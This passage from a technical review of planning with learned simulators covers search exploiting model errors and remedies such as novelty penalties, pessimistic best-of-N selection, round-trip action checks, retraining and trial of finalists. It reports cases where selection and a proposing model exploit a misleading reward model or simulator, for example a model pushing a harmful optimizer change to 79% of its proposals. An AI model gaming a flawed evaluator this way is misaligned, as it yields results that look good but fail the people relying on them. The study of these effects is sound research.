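On rope and cloth, every penalty weight did better than no penalty. On particles, the gain was small, and one weight made things worse. Jing and Boularias attribute the decline at higher weights to the penalty outweighing the goal. The main results use the best weight for each task, chosen using the same five scenes, so they probably somewhat overstate the benefit.

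The autoencoder shows the planner which predicted states resemble the recordings, but it adds no facts about the environment. Its weakness is that the simulator produces those states. If the simulator wrongly predicts an ordinary outcome for an odd plan, the novelty score will be low. This happened with the failing plans on Wall, whose predicted final states looked as normal as real ones.

Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to best-of-N selection among a language model's answers. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and then choose the answer with the highest

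r(y) − λ × (prediction error of the second network on y),

where r(y) is the reward model's score. This is pessimistic selection, which judges each candidate by a deliberately low estimate of its value and lowers that estimate most where the score is least trustworthy. In one example, a long and wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates fell to 996th place. For another question, a short correct answer rose from 976th to first.

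The penalty worked well on grade-school mathematics but only partly on the harder reasoning set. At N = 512, accuracy on the harder set was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the reward model and the penalty, and 22.1% with the penalty alone. The reward model was so misleading that the agent did best by ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer. When the two were combined, accuracy peaked at 18.5% before further selection reduced it to 11.0%. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from format, since typical answers state the result in the required form.

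A more accurate second network can make a worse detector. When Yu and colleagues used a larger network, its error in predicting the features fell by about half, but final accuracy dropped from around 82% to around 79%. The larger network had also learned to predict the features of unusual answers, so it no longer penalized them enough.

Another method limits how far the distribution of selected answers can move from the language model's usual distribution. Yu and colleagues report that this prevents the decline at large N but seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They think it seldom does better because it treats all unusual answers alike, and so also excludes better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their own penalty differs between two unusual answers only if the second network's errors on them differ.

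### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The states a simulator predicts for a plan should be ones the plan's actions could produce. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) applies this during planning. A network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes any difference between the inferred and planned actions. Tian and colleagues adapted the idea to simulators that predict one state for every block of five actions, and call their version a round-trip check.

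It needs one small network, trained beforehand on the same recordings as the simulator. The network learns to predict the sum of the five actions in a block from the encoded states at the block's start and end. Each iteration of CEM then runs as follows.

1. Sample 300 candidate plans of five blocks each.
2. Run each plan through the unchanged simulator to get the predicted states ẑ₀, …, ẑ₅ and the predicted cost ĉ.
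3. For each block, let the small network g read the summed action back from ẑₜ and ẑₜ₊₁. Subtract the planned sum sₜ, square the difference, and average over the five blocks: r = (1/5) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − sₜ‖².
4. Rank the plans by ĉ + β (σ_ĉ/σ_r) r, where σ_ĉ and σ_r are the standard deviations of ĉ and r among the 300 candidates.
5. Keep the best 30, fit a new distribution to them, and repeat.

The ratio in the fourth step puts both terms on the same scale, so only the weight β needs tuning. Tian and colleagues chose β using about 50 separate problems for each task.

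The network predicts the sum of the actions between two states because the states often don't determine the separate actions. One large step followed by four pauses can end in the same place as five small steps. A check on single actions would penalize a good plan for taking a different route from the one the network predicted. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums almost perfectly, but a version trained on single actions did no better than predicting their average.

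On Wall, the check raised the success rate of CEM's final plan from 0.39 to 0.76. The success rate was 0.64 with checks on single actions, 0.61 with an ensemble penalty that ranked plans lower when the released predictor and four retrained ones disagreed on them, and 0.56 when the search stopped at its best iteration. The check lengthened planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%. The table covers all thirteen combinations of simulator, task and planner, without replanning. "Share lost" is the share of problems that the planner solved at some iteration and then lost.

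| Simulator | Task | Planner | Share lost | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
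| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Success rose for all seven planners that lost more than 10% of their solved problems, and for five of them the gain was statistically significant. None of the six sound planners gained significantly, and five of them did somewhat worse. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring what share of its solved problems a planner loses, and leaving the planner alone if that share is small.

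The benefit shrinks with replanning. Success still rose from 0.70 to 0.81 on Cube, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall, because the standard evaluation there already stops each search early.

The small network can correct the simulator even though both learn from the same recordings. *World Action Verifier* (2026) offers the explanation that working out which action caused a plausible change can be much easier than predicting everything the action will do. The recordings can therefore be enough to teach the network to identify an action correctly even where the simulator has learned to predict its effects wrongly. On Wall, the movements commanded in the failing plans did not appear in the states predicted for those plans.

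To reject a bad plan, the check must find it less consistent than the good one, by enough to outweigh the simulator's mistaken preference:

λ (r_bad − r_good) > ĉ_good − ĉ_bad,

where λ is the full weight on r. A bad plan that agrees with its own prediction will pass. Suppose the simulator shows the arm moving exactly as commanded and a loose grip holding the cup. The network can read the right commands back from the arm's motion, but the real cup will fall. The simulator also receives the actions as input, so its predicted states may carry traces of them even when the predicted effect is wrong.

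CEM searches for plans with a low r as well as a low ĉ, so a longer search can find more plans that fool both networks. There is some sign of this on Wall, where success with the check fell from 0.76 after 30 iterations to 0.65 after 60. Without the check, success after 60 iterations was only 0.28. The longer search did no harm on Cube. The network that reads the actions back may also fail on odd plans. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that the errors of such networks accumulate at the edges of the training data.

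### Retraining on the plans the planner selects

If search keeps finding the simulator's errors, developers can execute the plans it finds, record what really happens, and train the simulator on the results. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with DINO-WM and gradient search. In each round, the planner produced a plan, a physics simulator executed it, and the true sequence of states went into the training set. The table shows success rates in percent, with replanning, and its last column is for a second method that uses no new recordings.

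| Task | Gradient search | After retraining on its own plans | CEM | Gradient search after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 82 | 96 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 92 | 98 |

Retraining on selected plans helped on PointMaze and had no effect on the other two tasks. It did not reduce the gap between the predicted and true distance to the goal. A plan of continuous movements has infinitely many similar plans, so gradient search may have moved from each corrected error to another one nearby. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap, and point instead to how the predicted cost varies from one plan to the next. Their plots of this cost show many small dips where gradient search can get stuck, and retraining hardly changed them.

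Their second method, adversarial training, addresses this problem directly. For each recorded step, it finds the small change to the state and action that most increases the simulator's error, then trains the simulator to predict the recorded next state despite that change. This smoothed out many of the dips and narrowed the gap. On Reacher, where they did not test the first method, success with gradient search rose by 34 points to 76%, compared with 66% for CEM.

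Adversarial training assumes, without adding data, that a slightly different action should have nearly the same result. This is reasonable for a ball rolling through a maze, but less safe where a centimetre decides whether a gripper closes on an object, since a simulator trained to ignore small differences could miss that. Agrawal and colleagues find that too large a change degrades performance. The method also covers only actions close to recorded ones, so it helps little with plans far from any recording.

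Feeding back real outcomes worked much better in a study where the candidates were ideas for training language models. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained one language model to propose changes to the way other models learn. Testing a change can take a full training run, about 45 GPU-hours in one of their settings, so they used GPT-6-Sol as a simulator to predict how much each change would help. Its prompt included 100 records of real experiments. The proposing model learned to make proposals that the simulator rated highly. Three times during training, they tested some of the highest-rated proposals in real experiments, 100 more in all, and added the results to the simulator's prompt.

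On 60 held-out research situations, the real gain averaged 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Executing randomly chosen proposals at the same three points instead gave a gain of 10.84. A simulator given 100 extra random records at the start and no later updates led to a gain of 14.76. The choice of experiments therefore mattered as well as their number.

In one case, the simulator predicted that an optimizer change would help one family of models, but it hurt them. Without corrective updates, the proposing model suggested that change more and more often, until it made up 79% of the proposals for that family. With updates, the share fell to 8%.

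Over a longer run without updates, the simulator's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing. With updates, it was still 61%. Lin and colleagues also had the original simulator, with only its first 100 records, judge the proposals from the updated run. It got 46% of pairs right at a point where the updated simulator got 61%, so the new records improved the judgements themselves. Between updates, the updated simulator still overestimated the proposals, but by less than half as much as the simulator that was never updated.

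Executing only top-rated plans corrects overestimates, but it never reveals a good plan that the simulator underrates. An alternative is to search for errors in either direction. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to find action sequences that a video model of Minecraft predicts badly, then retrained the model on them. A penalty kept the agent close to human-like play. On three new tasks, the error in predicted motion fell from 28.16 to 24.60. Retraining for just as long on ordinary play reduced it to 25.61, so most of the improvement came from fresh data and further training, and a smaller part from seeking out errors. When the penalty was weak, the agent produced large errors by swinging the camera about, and it found none of the new action combinations that the other versions found. *PROWL* ran each setting once and measured prediction error but did not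 test planning.

### Trying out a few finalists

The agent can execute the top few candidates and keep the best. Unlike all the other remedies, this measures what a plan is worth when executed. In the earlier example, one plan in a hundred was odd, with a score of 4 and a true value of −1. With 100 candidates and no trials, the chosen plan is worth 0.29 on average. Suppose the agent can test its top k plans without risk, and each test reveals the true value. It then fails only if all k plans are odd. The expected value of its choice rises to about 1.6 when it tests two plans, 2.2 with three, and 2.5 with five, the last of which is nearly as good as a perfect simulator would allow.

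This remedy can also fail when there are more candidates. With 1,000 candidates there are about ten odd plans, and all five finalists are odd about 94% of the time. The agent does much better if its finalists are of different kinds. Testing two plans, the top-scoring odd one and the top-scoring ordinary one, yields about 3.24. The agent must recognise which plans are odd to do this, but it needn't know whether the simulator overrates them. If the tests are noisy, the best result is again somewhat too high, and the agent should shrink it.

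When a real-world trial is too slow or too risky, the plan can be tried in a more accurate simulator instead. Li and colleagues describe a programming agent whose simulator writes imagined test reports for several candidate patches, so that only the highest-scoring patch has to go through the real tests. They also describe a web agent that rejects all its candidate actions if its confidence in all of them is too low, then requests new ones and includes the reasons for the rejection. This method did better than plain ranking on VisualWebArena. But the web agent gets no outside information, and each new round gives it another chance to find an action that its simulator and judge wrongly approve.

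Ko and colleagues' agent ran a machine-learning program it had selected only if the simulator's confidence in its prediction was low or the predicted score was the best so far. Otherwise, it relied on the prediction. Across five ways of selecting programs, this cut execution time by 30% to 40% compared with running every selected program. Final results changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 percentile points, mostly within the margin of error. The second condition matters most for unusual plans, because it ensures that the agent tests a confident overestimate before submitting it.

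The same rule can discard a good plan. The agent never ran a program that the simulator predicted would exceed the time limit, since such a run wastes the most time. But the simulator was least accurate at predicting timeouts. If it wrongly predicted one, no later step would reveal the mistake.

### Good plans that caution rejects

A penalty on novelty has the same difficulty with any plan that is both new and good. For example, an agent might have three candidate plans, one ordinary and two that are shortcuts of a kind absent from the training data. It subtracts 2 from the score of each shortcut because they are so unfamiliar.

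| Plan | Predicted score | Penalized score | Executed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary route | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| False shortcut | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| True shortcut | 4 | 2 | 4 |

When the pool holds the ordinary route and one shortcut, the penalty leaves the agent 3.5 better off if the shortcut is false and 1.5 worse off if it is true. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the agent rejects either shortcut when the penalty is above 1.5 and chooses either one when it is below 1.5. The two shortcuts have the same score and the same novelty, so no rule based on those two numbers can treat them differently.

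Whether the penalty helps on average depends on q, the probability that a top-scoring odd plan is genuine. An agent without the penalty gets an average of 4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1, and an agent with it always gets 2.5, so the penalty helps when q is below 0.7. False plans are more common among top-scoring odd plans than among odd plans in general, because selecting for high scores favours plans that the simulator overrates.

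Caution is most justified when the agent can't learn from a mistake or recover from it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that an agent restricted to a fixed dataset can't visit uncertain situations to correct its estimates, so optimism leads it to choose poorly supported actions that then fail. On the hard reasoning problems, the agent did best by ignoring the reward model, which suggests that unusual answers with high scores can be nearly all wrong.

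However, the same survey notes that a pessimistic agent avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that uncertainty penalties keep an agent from making full use of a model's ability to generalize. Simulators sometimes predict unfamiliar cases well, as Finn and Levine's did for objects their robot had never seen. On TwoRoom, action limits failed because they excluded good plans. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their own method is biased against unseen states. An agent that never tries odd plans also gathers no data about them, so it stays uncertain about them and has the same reason to avoid them.

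Where failure does little harm, it can help to do the opposite and favour uncertain plans. Ko and colleagues compared two otherwise identical agents, one that added a bonus for uncertain predictions and one that chose the best predicted score. The agent with the bonus reached an average leaderboard percentile of 45.4, compared with 38.6 without it. A bad choice wasted little more than computing time. Using the same bonus would be reckless for an agent deciding whether to submit an order or push a glass across a table.

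The round-trip check can tell some false shortcuts from true ones without a trial, but only where the recordings show what the planned movements do. If a plan is unlike anything in the recordings, telling whether its shortcut is real requires a source outside the simulator and its data, such as a physics engine, a rule book, a person who knows the task, or a trial.

In the example, an agent that can find out whether the shortcut is genuine gets 4 with probability q and 2.5 otherwise. At q = 0.5 that averages 3.25, which is 0.75 more than the penalized agent gets, so a test is worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by less than 0.75. At q = 0.1 the test is worth only 0.15. Its value peaks at 1.05 when q = 0.7, where the choice between trusting and penalizing odd plans is closest. The agent can estimate q only from top-ranked odd plans that somebody has tested, so an agent that rejects all odd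 plans can't find out whether its penalty is too strict.
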